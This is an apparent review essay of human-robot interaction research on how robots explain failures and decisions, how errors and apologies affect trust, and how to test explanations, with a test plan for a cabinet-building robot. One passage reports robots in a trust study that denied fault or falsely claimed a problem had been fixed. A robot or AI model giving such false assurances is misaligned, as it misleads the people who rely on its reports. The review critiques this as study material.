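Das and colleagues tested what an explanation of a fault should contain. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who diagnosed every fault correctly without help, assuming that these people weren't novices. The remaining 70 watched a simulated robot fail to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each participant diagnosed six failures without an explanation and then 12 more under one of five conditions. The examples below are for an object that the robot can't see.

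| What the explanation contained | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No message |
| The failed action | The robot couldn't find the object. |
| The failed action and its cause | The robot couldn't find the object because something was hiding it. |
| The last success and the failed action | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something was hiding it. |

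People who heard the cause improved significantly more at identifying faults than people who heard only about actions. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who heard nothing (p = 0.007). The explanation with all three parts scored highest and was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see.

The evidence for including the last success is weaker. The significant differences are between explanations that mention it and no explanation, so they don't show that it adds anything once people know the cause.

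Das and colleagues then trained a neural network in simulated kitchens to write the full explanation from data about the robot's state. When they tested it in a simulated office, 81.8% of its explanations matched the correct wording exactly. It had trouble telling whether an object was too far away or too close to other objects, and a person who believed the wrong explanation would move the wrong thing.

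In a second study, with 41 people, the network's explanations improved diagnosis compared with no explanation, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of scripted ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, and the researchers chose the best of ten trained networks by its performance in the same office, so a new workplace would be a harder test.

The system also relies on a list of six causes, each with one remedy. Das and colleagues left unknown faults to later work. A network trained on only six causes is likely to name one of them even when a failure has a different cause, so a real robot also needs to be able to say that it has stopped for an unknown reason.

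### When people have to do the fixing themselves

The people in those studies chose remedies on a screen. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people carried out the remedies themselves. Over four rounds, each person worked with a two-armed Baxter robot to put household objects on a shelf. When the robot failed, it gave a short message ("I can't carry the object. Carry it for me"), that message with the cause of the failure, or that message with both the cause and the robot's last success.

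How much the explanation helped depended on the fault. When the robot couldn't pick up an object, everyone handed it over, whatever the robot said. When the robot couldn't reach the right shelf, the message mattered a great deal. In the third round, 2 of the 11 people who always got the short message put the object in the right place, compared with 5 of the 11 who also heard the cause and 8 of the 11 who got the fullest message. Khanna and colleagues think the others understood that the robot had failed but used a higher shelf.

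The fullest message also contained a better instruction, asking people to use the part of the shelf the robot couldn't reach, while the other messages just asked them to place the object. This could account for much of the difference between 5 and 8. When an object was too heavy, adding the cause without a more specific instruction may even have made people less likely to resolve the fault. In the first round, 6 of 11 people who got that message resolved it, compared with 9 of 11 who got the short message and 32 of 33 who got the fullest one.

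Satisfaction with the first-round explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels (p = 0.29), so a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed these differences.

Khanna and colleagues also tried reducing the detail over time. One group got the fullest message in the first round and short messages after that. In the final round, 7 of the 11 people in this group resolved the out-of-reach fault, compared with 8 of 11 in the group that still got the fullest message. But only 4 had resolved it in the third round, and the groups are too small to show that the shorter messages worked as well.

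Later work supports telling people what to do. *RFM-HRI* (2026) collected reactions to staged failures of a hospital supply cart. People consistently preferred an acknowledgement combined with guidance they could act on, though their preferences also varied with the type of failure. In *REX* (2024), a robot that repaired a problem and explained the repair earned more trust and satisfaction than one that did nothing. Every explanation in that comparison came with a repair, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

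For the cabinet robot, "I've dropped the screws" is enough if the co-worker can see the box on the floor. If the box fell behind a rack, the robot should also say where it is.

### Asking for the right correction

Some failures happen because the robot has a false belief about its goal. Suppose an engineer teaches a robot arm to deliver cabinet panels by guiding it through the movement ten times. The engineer keeps the panel level every time, but the arm passes anywhere from 10 to 60 cm from a co-worker's head. These demonstrations don't show whether the distance is unimportant or the engineer was concentrating on the panel.

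Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way for the robot to notice this gap and ask about it. They assume that people are more likely to demonstrate a path τ the better it serves the goals they are attending to:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢ*(τ)).

Here φ*ᵢ* measures feature *i*, such as the distance from a person, along the path, θ*ᵢ* is how much the feature matters, and β*ᵢ* is how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. If β*ᵢ* is zero, every value of θ*ᵢ* fits the demonstrations equally well.

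The method works in five steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either pursue the feature or ignore it.
3. Calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features.
4. Name the most probable set and ask for new demonstrations that take it into account.
5. Learn from both sets of demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

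For the cabinet arm, suppose the observed variation in distance is four times as likely if the engineer neglected distance, while the variation in tilt is a tenth as likely if the engineer neglected tilt. If all four possibilities start out equally probable, their relative weights are 1 for neglecting neither feature, 4 for distance alone, 0.1 for tilt alone and 0.4 for both. The probability that the engineer neglected only distance is 4/5.5, or about 73%, so the robot asks about distance.

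Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real Franka arm that carried a mug across a table. The arm had learned too little about keeping away from people in one task and from a laptop in the other. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm follow its current best path, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature.

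| Before the new demonstrations | Change in quality of the learned goal | Workload (NASA-TLX) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the arm | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation improved path quality by about 2% of its full range in the test set. It was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but workload and preference did not differ significantly.

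Most of the benefit came from step 5. When every demonstration had equal weight, the explanation condition also made the learned goal worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the special weights, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation still matters because it gives the robot grounds for assuming that people attended to the named feature. People who only watched the arm often misjudged which feature was the problem.

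The request also made people less consistent about the features the arm hadn't named. An engineer who hears "I'm unsure about distance" may let the panel tilt, and a robot that learned about every feature from the new demonstrations would learn to tilt it too.

In this experiment, the explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers had told every participant that all four goals mattered. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature, or when the person doesn't care about the feature it names. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

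### What errors do to trust

An explanation may help people fix a fault but still leave them less willing to rely on the robot. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved shape puzzles with a real robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a 7-point scale after the first failure.

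The robot then carried on without mentioning the fault, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. When the fault it named was misplacing a piece or failing to grip one, it also corrected the error. For these two faults, people trusted the robot more when it gave either message than when it said nothing, and the vague and exact messages did not differ significantly. When the robot had frozen, the message made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already recovered.

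People may also respond to whether they can predict the next fault. After the second failure, participants rated the robot as less intelligent if it had failed in two different ways than if it had repeated the same fault (p < 0.05). Trust did not differ in this way, and the difference in perceived intelligence had disappeared by the third failure.

A robot's refusal to help can hurt trust as much as a fault. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that, halfway through, declined to help for 30 seconds. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell sharply in both groups, to 4.26 without the reason and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it (p = 0.026). Measuring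 trust only right after the refusal would have missed most of the reason's benefit.

A robot can sometimes make up for a failure by succeeding afterwards. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and then bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin lottery. A robot that failed and then succeeded, without apologizing or explaining, did as well in these bets as one that had only succeeded.

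Brain imaging suggests that the robot's manner matters too. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied people talking and making decisions with a humanoid robot. They used a wearable light sensor to measure activity at the front of the brain, and also measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, self-reported trust, and how often people changed their decisions to suit the robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 men, and a hidden operator controlled the robot. One version of the robot nodded, gestured and made eye contact, while the other said the same words without moving. After two sessions without errors, the robot began to interrupt people and defend its choices with illogical reasons.

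The errors reduced trust and influence with both versions of the robot. The expressive robot produced a stronger brain response, and when it made errors, people with more oxytocin trusted it less. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as heightened vigilance towards a partner who breaks social rules, although oxytocin is better known for its role in bonding. The link between oxytocin and trust is a correlation, and additional analyses with a balanced order of sessions supported it only weakly.

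In the study, the robot's errors were rude and illogical conversation rather than physical mistakes such as dropping boxes, and it never explained them. Still, the findings give designers a reason to be cautious about having a robot nod and gesture sympathetically during an explanation, because people may judge its next failure more harshly.

### Trust the robot hasn't earned

The puzzle experiment also supports an objection to explaining errors at all. If a vague apology restores about as much trust as a correct diagnosis and a repair, people may be responding to the apology rather than to evidence that the robot will do better. *Believing in BERT* (2016) had already found that people trusted a robot that made a mistake more if it apologised than if it stayed silent, and that they did not trust the apologetic robot significantly less than a more reliable one.

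*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for how a robot's message after a failure may affect trust. In an online game, people sent robots to deliver medicine or steered them by hand. The robots succeeded 75% of the time, whatever they said after a failure. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how likely trust was to stay high, or to recover from low to high, after each message.

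| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation with a remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. Yet people with high trust sent it alone on every simple delivery and 91% of the complex ones, according to the model's estimates. Messages that kept their trust high therefore led them to earn fewer points on average than they would have by steering, although some may have thought avoiding the steering was worth the lost points.

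Some of the long explanations also said that staff had fixed the problem and it wouldn't happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75%. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide the robot's fault, and the same should apply to promising a remedy that nobody has tested. False assurances may also stop working. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated, and a broken promise damaged trust more than simpler repairs did.

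An explanation can lower trust as well as raise it. A co-worker given an accurate explanation of a robot's worn gripper, for example, would know which loads the robot is likely to drop. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) includes methods for reducing excessive trust as well as for repairing lost trust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) proposes that a robot add warnings, or ask for confirmation of critical steps, when its user seems too trusting. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) suggests a rule that after repeated errors, even two, the robot automatically asks a person to confirm or switches to a safer method.

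The warning can include a track record. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people decide whether to let a robot pour corn into a pan. They see the robot's own estimate of success (8 times in 10), its record on a similar task (3 successes in 5), and the ways it may fail. The record is better evidence than the estimate, but three successes in only five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

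People may also ignore warnings. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found that people trusted a care robot over a human's memory whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. An explanation therefore works best when the robot changes the task as well as trying to change the person's opinion. If the cabinet robot has dropped two of its last ten boxes, it could say, "My gripper is slipping, so I won't carry the glass doors until someone has replaced the pads." Refusing to carry the doors protects them even if the co-worker isn't listening.

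## Testing whether explanations help the team

A workshop whose cabinet-building robot explains its decisions will want to know whether the explanations are worth the time they take. The answer depends on what the workshop measures. Explanations can keep co-workers better informed without making them faster, or lead them to like the robot more even though the cabinets take longer to build.

### What to measure, and whether it interrupts the work

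Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. At the cabinet bench, questions for the three levels might be "Where is the robot?", "Why is it going to the screw store?" and "When will the panels arrive?" In the usual test, known as SAGAT, the experimenter stops the task at a random moment, blanks the display and asks factual questions like these. A question about the robot's next action tests part of the third level.

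Stopping the task to question people disturbs the work that the explanations are supposed to improve. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested awareness in one experiment and teamwork in another. With a physical robot, stopping can also be dangerous. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) questioned people in the middle of simulated movements, but dropped these questions when 15 people worked with a real robot arm, partly for safety.

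| Measure | How to take it at the cabinet bench | Does it interrupt the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Pause the job, cover the display and ask | Yes |
| Prediction of the next action | Ask where the robot will go next | Yes, unless the question waits until afterwards |
| Task time | Time the job from start to finish | No |
| Idle time | Time the co-worker's waits on video | No |
| Errors caught | Count the robot's mistakes that the co-worker overrules | No |
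| Workload | Give the NASA-TLX questionnaire after the job | No |
| Trust and liking | Give questionnaires after the job | No |

Cameras can do some of the timing. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows a person's hands and the objects they handle, and recognises which step they are doing and whether they have done it correctly. An experiment with 14 people and a real robot measured task time, idle time and NASA-TLX scores. The system was built to divide work between person and robot, but the same kind of system could show when a cabinet-builder is waiting.

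Workload is harder to observe. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), skin conductance, heart rate and blink rate changed along with NASA-TLX scores when people controlling robots no longer worked side by side. At a workbench, though, lifting a panel also raises heart rate. Researchers can also give people a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops, as in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), which also recorded how quickly people reacted to changes. For example, someone building a cabinet could sort hinges while waiting for the panels.

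Researchers are also trying to estimate trust without questionnaires. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses the movements of people's heads and hands as they mix chemicals alongside a robot arm. Researchers still need questionnaires to check such estimates.

Tests should measure how often people accept the robot's correct advice as well as how often they catch its errors, because someone who overrules the robot every time will catch all of them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two rates. The agreement rate is how often people follow correct advice, and the recovery rate is how often they reject wrong advice and find the right answer themselves. Calibrated reliance means scoring high on both. The recovery rate matters because misleading advice can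 make people less accurate. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), it reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task.

These measures can give different results because an explanation saves time only if it changes what someone does. A co-worker who would have left the robot alone anyway may understand it better after hearing about the queue, but will wait the same 8 minutes. Trust can also change without any effect on the work. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, a study of a robotic gripping aid that gave no explanations, trust fell after the robot made errors, but workload and completion time did not change significantly.

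### Building a house with a software partner

Paleja and colleagues ran both their experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and a software partner had to build a house from 89 pieces. The partner could collect wood and stone, make tools and planks, and leave spare materials in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

The partner chose its actions with a small decision tree, which asks a few questions about the situation and picks an action according to the answers. A second tree guessed what the person was doing. The researchers compared three displays:

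- **No explanation.** The person saw only the game, including a live view of what the partner was doing.
- **Status.** A short phrase also gave the partner's current action, such as chopping birch wood.
- **Decision tree.** The display showed the whole tree and highlighted the branch in use.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes for questions about all three levels of awareness. Explanations did not significantly affect perception, presumably because people could already see both players' screens. Both kinds of explanation improved understanding (p < 0.05 for status and p < 0.001 for the tree), and the tree improved it more. Only the tree improved prediction (p < 0.05).

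These participants were watching, so reading the display didn't interrupt any work. Some questions were also about which facts the partner considered when choosing an action. The tree displayed those facts, so part of its advantage may come from people remembering what they had read.

In the second experiment, thirty people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, first built the house alone. They then built it three more times with the partner, once with each display, in random order. They thought they had three different partners, but the same program controlled all three. For half of the participants, the explanations also covered the partner's guess about what the participant was doing.

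The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 faster "experts" and 13 slower "novices". Novices finished significantly sooner with status messages than with either no explanation or the decision tree (p < 0.05 for both). The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the explanations included the partner's guess about them.

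Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so Paleja and colleagues analysed the two groups' ratings together. People rated the partner that showed a decision tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing. They trusted it significantly more only when the display left out the partner's guess about them. Ratings of how smoothly the team worked did not differ significantly, and the researchers do not report a significant difference in workload.

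A designer who looked at only one of these results could therefore choose any of the three displays.

| If the designer looked only at | The best choice would be |
|---|---|
| Understanding and prediction | Decision tree |
| Novices' building time | Status messages |
| Experts' building time | No explanation |
| Ratings of the partner | Decision tree |

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a helpful partner well enough, so reading about it took more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The expert result only just reached significance, with a test statistic of 2.09 against a threshold of about 2.03. The researchers also divided the participants after collecting the data, which gave them another chance to find a difference, though they based the division on how fast people built alone, before any explanations appeared.

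The live view also showed Minecraft experts what the partner was collecting. Even an experienced cabinet-builder has no such view of the screw store, so an explanation could still save them time.

Novices worked faster with the Minecraft status messages, which contained little more than a statement of the robot's action. Yet in the survey by Wang, Calandra and Klös, people rated such a statement alone as almost useless. People who are busy building may miss what their partner is doing even when it is on the screen.

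### A robot that reports its doubts

The Minecraft partner was designed to be helpful and always followed the policy it displayed, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested this in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, using a simulated robot that was sometimes wrong. The robot scouted buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and told its human teammate whether each one was safe. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

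The robot's software used a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a model for making decisions when the robot can't observe everything that matters. The software gave a probability to each possible state of the world, updated those probabilities after every sensor reading, and chose the action with the best expected result. Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote a sentence template for each part of the model, and the software filled in the current values.

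| Part of the model | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I think the café is safe." |
| Belief about the situation | "I'm 73% confident." |
| Likely outcome | "You have a 27% chance of injury without gear." |
| Latest observation | "My camera hasn't detected any gunmen." |
| Reliability of a sensor | "My camera misses gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Expected reward | "Gear will slow you down a little." |

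To see where the numbers come from, suppose that one building in five hides gunmen, and that the camera misses them 30% of the time but never gives a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the probability of gunmen falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 7%.

The robot then hears an unfriendly conversation, which is five times as likely if there are gunmen inside. The probability rises to

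(0.2 × 0.3 × 5) / (0.2 × 0.3 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 27%.

A robot that puts too much weight on speed might call the building safe both before and after hearing the conversation, even though the risk rises from 7% to 27%. If dying means repeating 10 minutes of searching, taking a minute to put on gear is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, so the person should wear it only in the second case. The person could tell the two cases apart if the robot also reported its confidence that the building is safe, which drops from 93% to 73%.

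In the experiment, people carried out three missions with one of six versions of the robot. Half of the versions were always right. The others had a faulty camera and sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each robot gave its verdict alone, its verdict with its confidence, or its verdict with readings from its three sensors: a chemical and weapons detector, a camera and a microphone. The researchers analysed data from 140 people. The results for the robot with the faulty camera were:

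| | Verdict alone | With sensor readings | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every result except how often people followed the robot. But with the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any result. People followed it 93.4% of the time when it gave only its verdict and 87.8% when it added its confidence. That drop could be due to chance, but people might plausibly hesitate when a robot reports less than full confidence, even if it is right.

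It may seem worrying that explanations made people trust a faulty robot more. A rough calculation suggests that they also became better at judging when to follow it. Let *a* be the agreement rate and *r* the share of wrong verdicts that people overruled. The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so

share of correct decisions = (5/6) × *a* + (1/6) × *r*,

share that followed the robot = (5/6) × *a* + (1/6) × (1 − *r*).

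Solving these equations gives an agreement rate of 78% when people saw only the verdict, and shows them overruling 43% of the wrong verdicts. The figures are 96% and 72% when people saw the robot's confidence, and 91% and 67% when they saw sensor readings. These estimates are approximate because people who had to restart may have met a different mix of buildings. But they explain how people could follow the robot more often and still catch more of its mistakes.

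*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes another explanation that didn't work. It reported only what the chemical detector and the camera had sensed. People could work out that the camera was faulty, but when it detected nobody, they still didn't know whether to wear gear. Although the explanation was long and sounded informative, they completed 43.0% of missions with the faulty robot, no better than when it gave only its verdict.

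The companion paper also shows two weaknesses in the main result. Its averages for the shared conditions match those in the first paper, so the two papers describe largely the same participants and don't provide independent confirmation of the result. The researchers ran the verdict-alone condition in a first round and added the two successful explanations in a second, so the people they compared took part at different times.

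The other weakness is that the companion paper excludes 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. The researchers assigned 50 people to the faulty robot with one of the successful explanations, but only 37 are in the results. If the missing 13 had failed every mission, the success rate would have been about 71%, still well above 52%. Dropouts alone therefore can't explain the improvement, though they may have exaggerated it.

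People who heard only the robot's confidence also felt that they understood how it made decisions, although a percentage doesn't explain that. Wang, Pynadath and Hill acknowledge that they measured how well people thought they understood the robot but didn't test their actual understanding. A better test would be to have people predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

### When an explanation hides an error

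Cohen and colleagues studied whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Their experiments involved no robot or shared physical work, so they don't show how people coordinate with a moving partner.

In the first experiment, 27 students tried to find the missing piece of a pattern in visual puzzles. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Only their confidence increased after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

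A second experiment with 100 students used ten puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. Students who read explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The fluent explanations may have made the errors harder to notice, but the differences in recovery between the types of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055), and neither were the differences in accuracy.

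The third experiment, with 80 students, used logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
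| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, students were significantly more accurate with the language model's explanations than with any other kind of support. These explanations were also the only support that made students more accurate than the AI alone. Students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the types of support, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the improvement.

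Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while a person solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. They acknowledge that the experiments used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality.

Another possible reason is the effort it takes to check an explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is easier than doing the task. When checking is hard, an explanation may make people more willing to follow advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers.

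The cabinet-builder can easily compare 8 idle minutes with 12 but can't check the forecast behind those numbers. A live picture of the screw store might therefore help them catch a false forecast more than a longer explanation would.

### Experiments with real robot arms

Recent experiments with physical robots support the use of short messages, though they mostly test messages about what a robot has understood, not why it acts. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm with a game controller. The arm guessed which object the person wanted and helped them reach it. In some conditions, people saw or heard its guess. Short messages gave only the most likely object, as a box on a screen or a spoken name, and longer ones added the robot's confidence in the alternatives.

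All four versions increased the share of time that the robot's guess was right and reduced how often the guess changed. The differences between the versions were not significant, so the extra detail brought no clear benefit. Belsare and colleagues took both measures from the robot's logs, without interrupting anyone. Their count of "corrective inputs" is the number of times the robot changed its guess, which is only an indirect sign that a person was correcting it.

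Trust, however, increased significantly with only one of the four versions, the single box on the screen, and only when people were sorting recycling from a cluttered table, not when they were putting groceries on a shelf. For the recycling, the single box raised trust to 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56. Preferences also changed with the task. For the shelf, 52% of people preferred the detailed screen, but only 16% did for the recycling, where 48% preferred the single box.

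San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, also found that people did not always prefer more information. Twenty-four people built structures from toy blocks with an industrial robot arm while wearing a headset that tracked their gaze. They requested blocks from the robot's side of the table by looking at them for 0.6 seconds. People preferred the middle of three levels of information, in which the headset showed what the robot had understood and the robot then acted without asking them to confirm. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that confirmation tires people when little is at stake.

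To test whether explanations distract people at a busy bench, an experiment has to keep its participants busy. Using real robot arms doesn't guarantee this. In the mug-carrying experiment by Merker and colleagues, workload was generally low, perhaps because nobody was in a hurry.

### A test plan for the cabinet robot

The workshop could compare three versions of the robot, which differ only in what they say before the first trip.

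| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Silent | None |
| Empty message | "I'm going over to the screw store now, and then I'll come back here again." |
| Reason | "A queue is about to form at the screw store, so I'm going there first." |

The message that gives a reason and the empty message that doesn't are both 15 words long. If the reason works better than silence but no better than the empty message, people are probably responding to the robot's voice or to the reminder that it is leaving. Before recruiting anyone, engineers should check that the reason accurately reflects why the robot made its decision. Otherwise, the test will only measure how persuasive the reason is.

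Each person works with all three versions, in separate weeks. Someone who hears about a queue while using one version will still know about it when using the next, so each version needs a different cause of delay, such as a queue, a lift closure or a shift change. Each cause should add the same amount of time. The team should rotate the causes between versions, change the messages to match, and use all six possible orders of the versions equally often.

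In each session, the person builds four cabinets, and the robot's forecast is deliberately wrong for one of them. The person needs a way to detect the error, such as a notice at the bench that the screw store has opened a second counter. Unrelated notices should appear during work on the other three cabinets, so that the presence of a notice doesn't reveal the error.

Following the robot always means 8 idle minutes, while overruling it means 12 if the forecast is right and 4 if it is wrong. The averages over four jobs are:

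| What the co-worker does | Average idle time |
|---|---|
| Overrules the robot only when it is wrong | 7 minutes |
| Always follows the robot | 8 minutes |
| Always overrules the robot | 10 minutes |

Blind obedience adds only 1 minute per job compared with perfect judgement, so idle time is a poor way to detect it. The team should therefore report the agreement and recovery rates separately. Both are needed because someone who always wants the panels first will overrule every wrong forecast by luck.

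Half of the participants should be experienced cabinet-builders. To identify them, the researchers can time everyone building a cabinet alone, as Paleja and colleagues did, but they should set the cutoff time before the main test begins.

Each person should have two sessions with each version. By the second session, they may already know about the queue, so explaining the reason may no longer be worth the 10 seconds it takes.

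To avoid interrupting the work, the team records idle time, task time and every order to the robot during the jobs, and leaves questionnaires on workload, trust and liking until the end of the session. The session also ends with a prediction test on new cases, such as "No queue is due tomorrow. Which load will the robot fetch first?" If the team wants to pause the work to ask about awareness, it should do so on an extra job that doesn't count towards the times.

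The number of participants depends on how much their results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* minutes between two versions, at the usual 5% level, the team needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*s*/*d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within each person. If a pilot test suggests that *s* is 2 minutes, detecting a difference of 1 minute takes 32 people, or 36 if each order of versions is to have the same number.

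A team needs far more people, about 63 in each group, to find out whether the reason helps novices by 1 minute more than it helps experts. Paleja and colleagues had groups of 13 and 17, although they used a different measure. If a team with 36 people finds a difference between its novices and experts, it should test that difference again.

With two-hour sessions, testing 36 people would take 432 hours, or about 11 weeks on one robot at 40 hours a week. Leaving out the second sessions would halve this, but the results would cover only people's first experience of each version.

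The team should also choose one main measure in advance, such as idle time. If it tests eight independent measures at the 5% level and explanations have no effect, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), for example, people rated the robot as more dependable with one style of explanation than with another (p = 0.047), but the p-value rose to 0.134 after correction for multiple comparisons. The team should include everyone who starts the test in the results where possible, and it should report how many people dropped out of each version.

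It helps to decide beforehand what each result would change:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The reason and the empty message work equally well | Use a shorter message or a sound |
| People follow correct advice more but catch fewer errors | Give them a way to check the forecast |
| The benefit disappears in the second session | Explain only when the cause is new |
| People like the robot more but work more slowly | Keep the explanation only for people who ask |
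| Experienced builders are slower with the reason | Repeat the test with more of them, and let them mute it meanwhile |
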